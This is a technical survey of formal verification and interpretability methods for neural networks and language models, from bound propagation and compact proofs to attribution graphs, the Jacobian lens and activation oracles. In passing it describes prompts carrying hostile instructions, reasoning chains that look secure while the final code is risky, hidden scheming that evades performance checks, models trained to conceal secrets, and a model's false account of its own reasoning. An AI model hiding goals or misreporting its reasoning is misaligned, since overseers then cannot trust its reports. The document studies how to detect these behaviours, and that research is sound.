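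GPU memory is another limit. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the calculation over two GPUs. Dividing both the weights and the bound calculations halved peak memory, but forced them to use intervals in places, which produced the loose bounds described above. Dividing only the storage of the weights left every bound identical to the last bit and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Their largest network, which they used to measure memory, has about a billion weights but only one hidden layer. Dividing the storage of the weights barely helped with branch and bound, which also stores tunable slopes for every open case. For one digit classifier, these slopes filled about 1.5 GB, while the weights took up 1.5 MB.

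safeNLP is the only benchmark in the table that involves language. Its tasks include detecting when a user asks a chatbot if it is human. A language model converts each sentence into a vector, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the vector. The benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the vectors for a set of rewordings of a sentence. The proof about the classifier covers every point in the box. It does not cover the language model that produces the vectors, and the vector for a new rewording may fall outside the box.

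Zhang and colleagues certified next-token predictions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Their certificates cover a small box around the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. The box reaches only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different token, so it contains no other text. The certificates for the full network also depend on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. Samples can miss the worst case, so these certificates are not proofs, although a search over 150 combinations of text and box size for GPT-2 found no counterexample. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify individual components of language models and say that current verifiers do not scale to the whole model.

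### Bounds on what a language model writes

Bound propagation describes one run of the network for many nearby inputs. BEAVER instead takes one fixed prompt and bounds the probability that a response to it passes a given check. It always examines the most probable response first, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order could resolve all responses above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the network.

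One of their tasks is completing C and C++ code. A completion fails if it matches a rule in an automated detector of insecure code. They called a prompt "risky" if the model provably fails more than 10% of the time, and "safe" if it provably fails at most 10% of the time. Across the five models they tested, 97 to 155 of the 300 prompts were risky, 19 to 59 were safe, and 120 to 161 were undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes, with responses capped at 32 tokens, or a few lines of code. Longer responses take longer to check because there are more partial responses to explore.

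To generalize beyond individual prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a distribution that pairs 32 coding requests with hostile instructions. For Llama-3.3-70B, 155 prompts were risky. A standard confidence interval for proportions shows, with 95% confidence, that at least 46% of the distribution is risky for that model. The lower bound for every other model was at least 27%. These certificates give only lower bounds on the risk. An upper bound would have to count the undecided prompts as risky too, which would bring Llama's count to 275 out of 300.

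They also tested two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. When the code drafted in the chain passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. Reviewers often judge such a model by reading the chain, so they could miss these risks.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) address harmful responses that are too rare for sampling to find. After 1,000 harmless samples, the usual statistical method can only place the probability of harm between 0 and 0.53%, with 99% confidence. Nazeri and colleagues take the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless responses, and shift the activations in that direction to make harmful text more likely. They then compute the exact probability of each harmful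 response they find under the unmodified model. The sum of these probabilities is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm, even if the direction has nothing to do with harmfulness, because the direction only guides the search. The method can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues found that it certified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER for the same amount of computation.

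Properties can also concern the order of events in a text. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats generation as a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from one state to the next. It checks formulas in a probabilistic temporal logic over several generated tokens.

### From a transformer to an automaton

Another strategy is to replace the transformer with something simpler and verify the replacement. In October 2026, Agarwal and colleagues published a method for turning a transformer into a weighted automaton, which is a finite automaton with a number on every transition. The automaton scores a string by multiplying the numbers along each path that reads it and adding the results. Algorithms for comparing and checking such automata have existed for decades.

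The conversion relies on an attention layer's ability to process a text one token at a time. For a fixed query, the layer needs to keep only a running total of the unnormalised weights and a running weighted sum of the values, and it divides the sum by the total at the end. The algorithm then builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each cell holds the network's output on that beginning followed by that ending. If the table has rank r, meaning that all its rows are linear combinations of r of them, an automaton with r states reproduces the network exactly on texts up to the chosen length. If the rank is higher than r, the algorithm keeps the r strongest patterns in the table, and a theorem bounds the resulting error.

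The construction covers a single attention layer, with no feed-forward layers, and texts below a fixed length. The length limit is severe because the table already has about 10^20 cells with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, so Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer.

They also propose a test that uses only samples of a model's output to decide whether the model is within a distance ε of a given automaton. As defined, the test must accept any model whose distance is just below ε and reject any model whose distance is just above it. No finite number of samples is enough to distinguish these cases, so a working version would need separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting, with a gap between them.

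The guarantees in this section quantify over very different things:

| Source | What it guarantees | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2's next-token prediction does not change | Every point in a tiny box around one prompt |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, single prompt | The probability of passing a check lies between two numbers | Every response to one prompt, up to a length limit |
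| Wadhwa and colleagues, many prompts | At least a stated share of prompts is risky, with 95% confidence | Prompts drawn from one distribution |
| Nazeri and colleagues | The probability of harm is at least a stated number | Responses to one prompt |
| Agarwal and colleagues | An automaton matches the network within an error bound | Every text up to a length limit, for one attention layer |

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

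Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded ones. In real arithmetic, x1 + x2 is at most 0.3 whenever x1 is at most 0.1 and x2 is at most 0.2. But a computer adding 0.1 and 0.2 in standard double precision returns 0.30000000000000004, because it stores neither number exactly and rounds the sum. Such an error is harmless when the proven bound is well below the limit, as in the example network, where the maximum is 2 and the limit is 2.5. It matters when the bound is close to the limit or when someone has built the network to exploit rounding, as Szász and colleagues did.

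This problem arose at VNN-COMP when the organisers tried to settle disagreements between tools. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the specification's limits by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove the property while another "disproved" it with an input just outside the allowed range, and both answers could count as correct. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample must now satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers recompute the network's output with fixed software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its answer no longer counts against tools that reported a proof. In borderline cases the verdict can still depend on the software and hardware.

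A verifier can keep its bounds sound under floating-point arithmetic by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and by adding the network's own possible rounding errors to the uncertainty. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, can compute bounds that are sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. The added uncertainty grows with the number of operations and is larger at the 16-bit precision that many language models use. BEAVER avoids part of the problem by running the network, so its bounds apply to probabilities that a real machine computed, though another machine may compute slightly different ones.

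### Why robustness is far from correctness

A proof of robustness shows that a network gives the same answer to nearby inputs, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model asked for a sorting function writes `sorted(set(xs))`, which drops duplicates, the proof would show that it writes the same faulty function for slightly different inputs.

A coding model should sometimes change its output when a single word of the request changes. For example, replacing "ascending" with "descending" changes which program is correct. A useful definition of robustness would have to list the changes that leave the task the same, which is hard to do for ordinary language. A model's output may also change when the task stays the same. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 changes its next-token prediction for 21% of paraphrases that replace a single word with a synonym. No verifier can prove robustness in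 those cases, because the model is not robust.

"Writes correct code" is also a much larger claim than any in the competition, where properties are inequalities on a few output numbers. It means that, for every prompt in some set, every program the model might write does what the prompt asked on every input. Robustness certificates for language models cover one prompt and one next token. BEAVER covers all short responses to one prompt and relies on the check to assess the program's behaviour. If the check is a set of tests, BEAVER bounds the probability of passing those tests.

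## Proofs built on an explanation of the network's mechanism

Bound propagation works the same way whatever a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed that knowing how a very small transformer works makes it easier to prove a guarantee about its performance. The explanation shows which inputs the proof can treat together, which shortens the proof. The proof can also be used to judge the explanation, because an explanation that misses part of what the network does gives a weaker guarantee.

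### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

The models take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each is a transformer with one attention layer, one attention head and no feed-forward layers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting weights, and on average they answer 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly.

Each proof establishes a lower bound on a model's accuracy, the share of the 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs that the model gets right. The bound covers every input and concerns correctness, unlike the robustness certificates in the previous section. Such a bound is possible because "the largest of four numbers" is an exact specification.

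In a network this simple, the score of each candidate answer is the sum of the attention head's contribution and a direct contribution from the last number, which bypasses the head. Gross and colleagues worked out how the head operates by multiplying the weight matrices together. It gives more attention to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number. The head then copies what it attends to, so attention to 50 raises the score of the answer "50" far more than any other score. The order of the numbers has little effect, and the direct contribution is small.

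On the input 50, 48, 20, 10, the 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 48, and the other two numbers get almost none, so the 50 gets about 92% of the attention. The input 50, 49, 49, 49 is harder. The 50 gets only about 53%, and the three 49s share the rest, so a small effect from elsewhere in the network could change the answer.

### Three proofs of different lengths

Each proof has two parts. The first is an ordinary mathematical proof that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any network of this design, never returns more than the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one trained model, and the number of arithmetic operations in it is the length of the proof. Since the mathematical part holds for all weights, a mistaken explanation of the network can lower the accuracy that the proof guarantees but cannot make the guarantee false.

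The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. It needs about 2^47 operations and gives the exact accuracy, which is 0.9992 on average.

The "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take the input 10, 30, 50, 20. Suppose the model is correct on the inputs ending in 20 that contain only 50, 20 and 10, and on those that contain only 50, 20 and 30. Gross and colleagues can then prove that it is correct on the original input, because the effects of 10 and 30 combine as an average. They therefore only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers, so the work grows with 64^3 instead of 64^4. They also assume the worst possible order of the numbers, and they calculate the effect of each pair of numbers once and reuse it. The proof takes about 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy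 of 0.9531.

The "sub-cubic" proof avoids going through all the triples by relying on the explanation that numbers well below the largest get little attention. It groups these numbers together and assumes that the model always receives the most damaging one. It also bounds several parts of the network separately. The proof takes about 2^21 operations, a sixteenth as many as the cubic proof, but guarantees only 0.702.

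Bounding parts separately can give a much weaker bound. For example, let f be 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. Let g be about 0 when y = 0 and about 10 when y = 1, varying by up to 0.1 either way with another variable z. The sum f + g is always at least 9.9. But the separate minimums are 0 for f and −0.1 for g, which add up to only −0.1, because they occur at different values of y. If we first subtract the average of g for each y from g and add it to f, the new f is always 10, the new g is at least −0.1, and the bound is 9.9 again. This trick helps only if g depends mainly on y, and we use the explanation of the network to find where that is the case. Without the trick, the sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 0.349 instead of 0.702.

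| Proof | What it uses about the network | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2^47 | 2^30 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | Attention averages its inputs, and their order hardly matters | 2^25 | 2^14 | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | Also, larger numbers get more attention | 2^21 | 2^13 | 0.702 |

The "unexplained dimensionality" of a proof is the number of values we would still have to measure to know the model's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right. A brute-force proof uses no such assumptions, so we would have to measure all 64 scores for each of the 64^4 inputs, or 64^5 = 2^30 values. Across 102 proof strategies, proofs with lower unexplained dimensionality tended to be shorter.

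The evidence that tighter bounds reflect better explanations is weaker. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern, "larger numbers get more attention". In models where this pattern was more dominant, the guaranteed accuracy was higher without a longer proof. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, how dominant the pattern was accounted for about 41% of the variation between models.

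Gross and colleagues also tested the method on 604 more models that find the largest of a different number of inputs. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research groups whose explanations of the same small model both appeared valid but contradicted each other. After comparing four approaches to interpretability on criteria from the philosophy of science, they consider compact proofs a promising one. If two rival explanations each led to a proof, researchers could compare the proofs' lengths and guarantees.

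### Why small errors make the bounds empty

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, replacing the parts of the network it does not cover with zeros or average values and checking whether the behaviour survives. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, the average accuracy moved from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so position seems irrelevant. A proof is stricter, because it must assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would disrupt the behaviour most.

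Suppose a component adds up 10,000 errors, each +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total is typically around 100 in magnitude, but a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for 10,000. If this hundredfold gap arises in each of three successive layers, the bound may be a million times looser than the typical error. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors.

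The problem arose within a single attention layer. The table of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices. Replacing the table with its strongest pattern leaves a small error. Simplifying each matrix first would save work, but the proof must then assume that the separate errors combine in the worst way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee becomes trivial. In another variant, which used only a standard approximation for the direct contribution of the last number, the guaranteed accuracy was 0.00034%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

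Multiplying the matrices out avoids the problem, but it is brute force applied to one component. Gross and colleagues had to do this for the part of the head that copies numbers, because they did not understand its weights well enough to take a shortcut. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors do not build up across layers. That would make this kind of proof harder to apply to language models, which have dozens of layers, as well as feed-forward layers and normalisation steps that the models they studied lack.

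### Circuits that provably match the network

Another way to combine proofs with interpretability is to use a verifier to choose the circuit. Most methods for finding circuits check a candidate only on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a proof instead. They join the full network to a copy in which everything outside the candidate circuit is held at fixed values, such as zero. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that, given the same input, the two halves' output scores never differ by more than a set tolerance. Because the joined network is an ordinary network, existing verifiers can handle it without changes.

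This guarantees input robustness, meaning that the circuit agrees with the network on every input in small regions around chosen examples. Patching robustness concerns the values substituted for the missing components. Zero is an arbitrary value that a network may never produce in practice, so the verifier proves that the circuit still agrees with the network when those components take any values they could have on a whole region of inputs.

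Hadad and colleagues also guarantee minimality, which can be defined in several ways. They illustrate this with a network that combines six components by "exclusive or" (xor), which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. On inputs x1 and x2, the components compute x2, x1, x1, (x1 xor x2), (x1 xor x2) and 0. The repeated components cancel, so the network returns x2. A circuit of the first three components also returns x2, and removing any one of them makes it wrong on some inputs. But removing both copies of x1 leaves a single component that still returns x2. A search that removes components one at a time can therefore stop at the three-component circuit and miss the smaller one.

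The search cannot get stuck in this way if adding components to a good circuit never spoils it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when the verifier checks input and patching robustness together, under certain conditions on the regions. The search then finds a circuit from which no component can be removed, alone or with others, without spoiling it, although a different circuit might still be smaller. To find the smallest one, they look for groups of components from which every good circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest set that includes a member of every group is a lower limit on the size of any good circuit.

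They tested the methods on image networks. The table compares circuits that passed a test on samples with circuits that the verifier proved to be robust to changes in the input:

| Images | Sample-tested circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, sample-tested | Average size, proved | Average time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
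| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold throughout the region. They are only slightly larger than the sample-tested circuits, but those take less than half a second each to find. The results suggest that agreement on samples is poor evidence about even the nearest untested inputs.

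These methods are still far from working on language models. The components are single neurons or image filters in networks small enough for the verification competition, and the search calls the verifier again for each component it tries to remove. The regions are ranges of pixel values, which have no close equivalent for text. A proved circuit shows only which components are sufficient, so someone still has to work out what, for example, 19 image filters compute together.

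### Estimates in place of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded from it that proofs are the wrong goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour. Ruling these out means proving a lack of structure, which is notoriously hard. For example, nothing seems to favour any digit in π, so one would expect a tenth of its digits to be zeros, but as of 2024 mathematicians considered a proof out of reach.

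ARC instead proposes "heuristic explanations", which give a best estimate rather than a bound. They assume that the parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relationship. For the 10,000 random errors above, the estimate would be about 100. This estimate is not a proof, because it would change if someone later showed that the errors line up. For the models that find the largest number, ARC adapted the cubic proof in this way and came much closer to the true accuracy than any of the shorter proofs did.

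ARC measures the quality of an explanation by adding two kinds of surprise, in bits: the number of checks that came out right for no apparent reason, and how unlikely the behaviour still seems once we accept the explanation. For example, suppose a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs returns "true" for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, or 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an "or", which returns "true" for three quarters of random inputs, lowers the total to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Confirming this takes 23 checks and leaves nothing unexplained, so the total is 23 bits.

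In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete target, set out in *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to estimate a network's average behavior is to run it on random inputs. ARC conjectures that an estimate deduced from the weights can always be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation, given suitable hints about the network's structure. Such estimates could matter most for catastrophic failures too rare to show up in a sample.

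ARC has such methods for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for feed-forward networks whose inputs follow a normal distribution. Like bound propagation, the algorithm works through the network layer by layer, but it carries an approximate probability distribution instead of a worst-case range. The same approach gives the average output of the small network from the previous section, y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2), without running it on any inputs. If x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The average of each ReLU is then 1/√π, or about 0.564, so y averages about 1.128.

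In deeper networks the activations are no longer exactly normal, so the algorithm also tracks how they vary together and, for more accuracy, how far they depart from a normal distribution. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows with the width of the network. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method also beat sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

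Training makes the problem much harder, because a trained network has structure that a random one lacks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks that tests how far this kind of understanding reaches. Several of them read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest:

- With 10 weights and two numbers, ARC's explanation predicts one error in about 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate.
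- With 32 weights and three numbers, ARC believes it more or less understands the network.
- With 432 weights and ten numbers, it does not. The researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest with one number left out. But most of the remaining 11 of the 16 neurons have too many connections to untangle in this way.

ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match the accuracy of sampling on the 432-weight network. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC's vice president of research still described this target as surprisingly difficult for such small models (Hilton, 2026).

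The larger plan has more basic gaps. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher writes that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding learned structure and using it to improve an estimate. Reading the finished weights may also not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights could hide a mechanism in the same way. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the structure form during training. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that a search for good explanations has to cover any hidden scheming by the model, which does not affect its measured performance, without wasting effort on everything else that does not affect it. Someone at ARC replied that the group's answers to such questions were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025.

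### Programs and networks that are easier to explain

Another way to avoid the problem is to study something simpler than an ordinary transformer, such as programs in the counting language C-RASP. Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for control software in which every variable is a stream of values. For example, "the number of a's so far" becomes the previous count, plus 1 if the current letter is an a. An existing tool, Kind2, can then either prove that two programs accept the same strings of every length or return a string on which they differ.

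A random search generates the programs. It starts with some program, makes small edits, and mostly keeps the edits that help the program classify more example strings correctly. When Kind2 finds a string that the candidate program gets wrong, the search adds it to the examples and continues. When given a correct program to shrink, the tool found an equivalent program and proved the equivalence within the time limit on 15 of 18 tasks. When it had to satisfy both a set of examples and a partial specification, it succeeded on 11.

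These proofs are about the programs, not any trained transformer. Jiang and colleagues' search does not use a network's weights, and they point out that existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealised networks. To transfer a guarantee to a real model, someone would also have to prove that the model matches the program.

OpenAI researchers instead changed how they train the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. The circuits for 20 simple coding tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

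In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in an early layer is active on either kind of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections, but its components have 41 in total, so a proof about the full model would also have to bound the effect of the other 32.

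Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages a bracket signal over all the text so far instead of counting the open brackets. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. These experiments are good evidence that the explanation is right, but they don't prove it.

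Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. They have not yet managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They have preliminary results for a sparse model trained to imitate an ordinary one layer by layer, which could help explain the ordinary model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

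## What interpretability tools find inside language models

Researchers cannot yet prove claims about language models as large as those behind chatbots from explanations of how they work. They study these models with tools that turn activations into labels, words or diagrams, and then test the results by experiment.

Case studies often fail to distinguish three claims of different strength. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Suppose a tool detects "rabbit" in the activations at the end of the first line. The weakest claim is that the information is present, so someone who saw only those activations could work out the word. A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so changing that part of the activations would change the rhyme. The strongest is that "rabbit" at this point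 fully accounts for the model's choice of rhyme.

Correctly reading information from a model's activations is evidence only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output. Showing that nothing else matters is harder, because any part of the network they haven't examined might also contribute.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

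A probe is the simplest tool. To detect Spanish, researchers collect activations from texts in Spanish and in other languages, label them, and fit weights w and an offset b so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 when the activation h comes from Spanish text and close to 0 otherwise. The output is a single number, and it answers only the question that the researchers thought to ask. Some probes look for signs that code is incorrect. Even a perfect probe shows only presence, since the network may compute a fact and then ignore it.

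A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It converts an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = max(0, W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ f_i. The first term penalises differences between the activation h and its copy ĥ, and the second pushes most of the feature strengths f_i to zero. An activation might then be 3.1 times one feature plus 1.4 times another, with a remainder that no feature captures. Training does not name the features, so a person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a label, such as "Texas".

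Those labels can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied a feature that detects a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9, but they first took it to mean "the sum ends in 5". They could catch the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but few concepts can be tested so completely.

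Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A general feature can also fail to activate on examples covered by more specific features, so it represents something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

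### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features lead from a prompt to the next token. Ameisen and colleagues build one in four steps.

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the outputs of the feed-forward layers instead of copying an activation. Each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
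2. They choose a prompt and substitute the features for the feed-forward layers. They add correction terms, called error nodes, wherever the prediction is off, and fix the attention shares at the values they had in the original model. On this prompt, the resulting network gives exactly the original output.
3. With attention fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum. The contribution of one feature to another is its strength multiplied by a connection weight, so a "Dallas" feature with strength 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature adds 1.2.
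4. They remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Someone then groups similar features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers checked it on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model therefore uses an intermediate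 step for the state, but the graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also contradict the graphs. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

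By their makers' estimate, attribution graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey and colleagues published the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues give several reasons:

- Fixing the attention shares means that the graph cannot explain them. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but not to the reason the model attended to it, which is that "Aunt" came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph likewise leaves out how the model picked 1945.
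- Error nodes have no explanation. When someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.
- The graph shows only active features, although a model may give a false answer because its "can't answer" features were switched off.

The substitute network can also match the original's output by a different route. In the 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues used for testing, the substitute without error nodes chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of moderately difficult prompts. With error nodes the outputs match by construction, so the researchers changed activations in both networks and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later and diverged increasingly after that. *Cross-Layer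 Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the risk on a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of single-step shortcuts, which the pressure to use few features encouraged. The intervention on "Texas" is therefore better evidence than the graph that suggested it.

### The Jacobian lens

An older tool called the logit lens converts an activation from a middle layer directly into token scores, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It does this with W_U, the matrix the model normally applies to its final activation. The scores make sense for late layers but not for earlier ones, where the model represents the same concepts in different coordinates.

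In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a correction for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t would shift the final activation at the same token and at every later token t′. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, which they average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

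J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

If we multiply a middle-layer activation by J_ℓ, normalise the result and multiply it by W_U, we get a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. The top few are words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that depend on a similar unstated fact, such swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

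Another experiment separates presence from use unusually well. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages with different tasks, and replaced the passage's language with another one in the activations. For a Spanish passage, with "French" swapped in, the results were:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
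| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the readouts for every kind of task, but the swap changed only the answers that named the language or reasoned from it. The model must have continued the text using information about Spanish that the swap did not change. A reader could not tell from the readouts alone which tasks the swap would affect.

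The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the readouts. When the model was asked how long the lines were, the numbers appeared, and swapping them changed its answer. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a model is not keeping track of something.

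At any layer, the combination of up to about 25 lens words that best matches an activation accounts for at most 10% of its variance, the amount by which activations differ from one another. That small share can still matter a lot. For 90 prompts with an unstated intermediate fact, the researchers found a direction for the fact without using the lens, then split it into the part that lens words could express and the rest. Swapping the expressible part, 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens words fixed. This experiment comes closer than most case studies to showing that little besides the expressible part matters for one step of reasoning, although over a third of the answers did not follow the swap.

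Each lens direction stands for a single token, so the basic method can miss concepts that take several tokens to write. Readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) attributes some of the noise to positions with erratic derivatives, which distort the average. The paper's modified version groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. It found intermediate steps more reliably than the original. The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that on GPT-2, a far smaller model, the lens did not work as described.

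### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in sentences. *LatentQA* (Pan and colleagues) introduced the task to get more information from activations than the single number a probe gives. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended it to questions of any kind.

The user writes a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and puts placeholder tokens in front of it. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

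h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so activations from different layers end up with comparable strength. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions given to the model, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to produce up to 20 tokens from before or after the activations. Training took only 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights. The oracles also recovered secrets from models trained to conceal them, though they had not been trained on that task.

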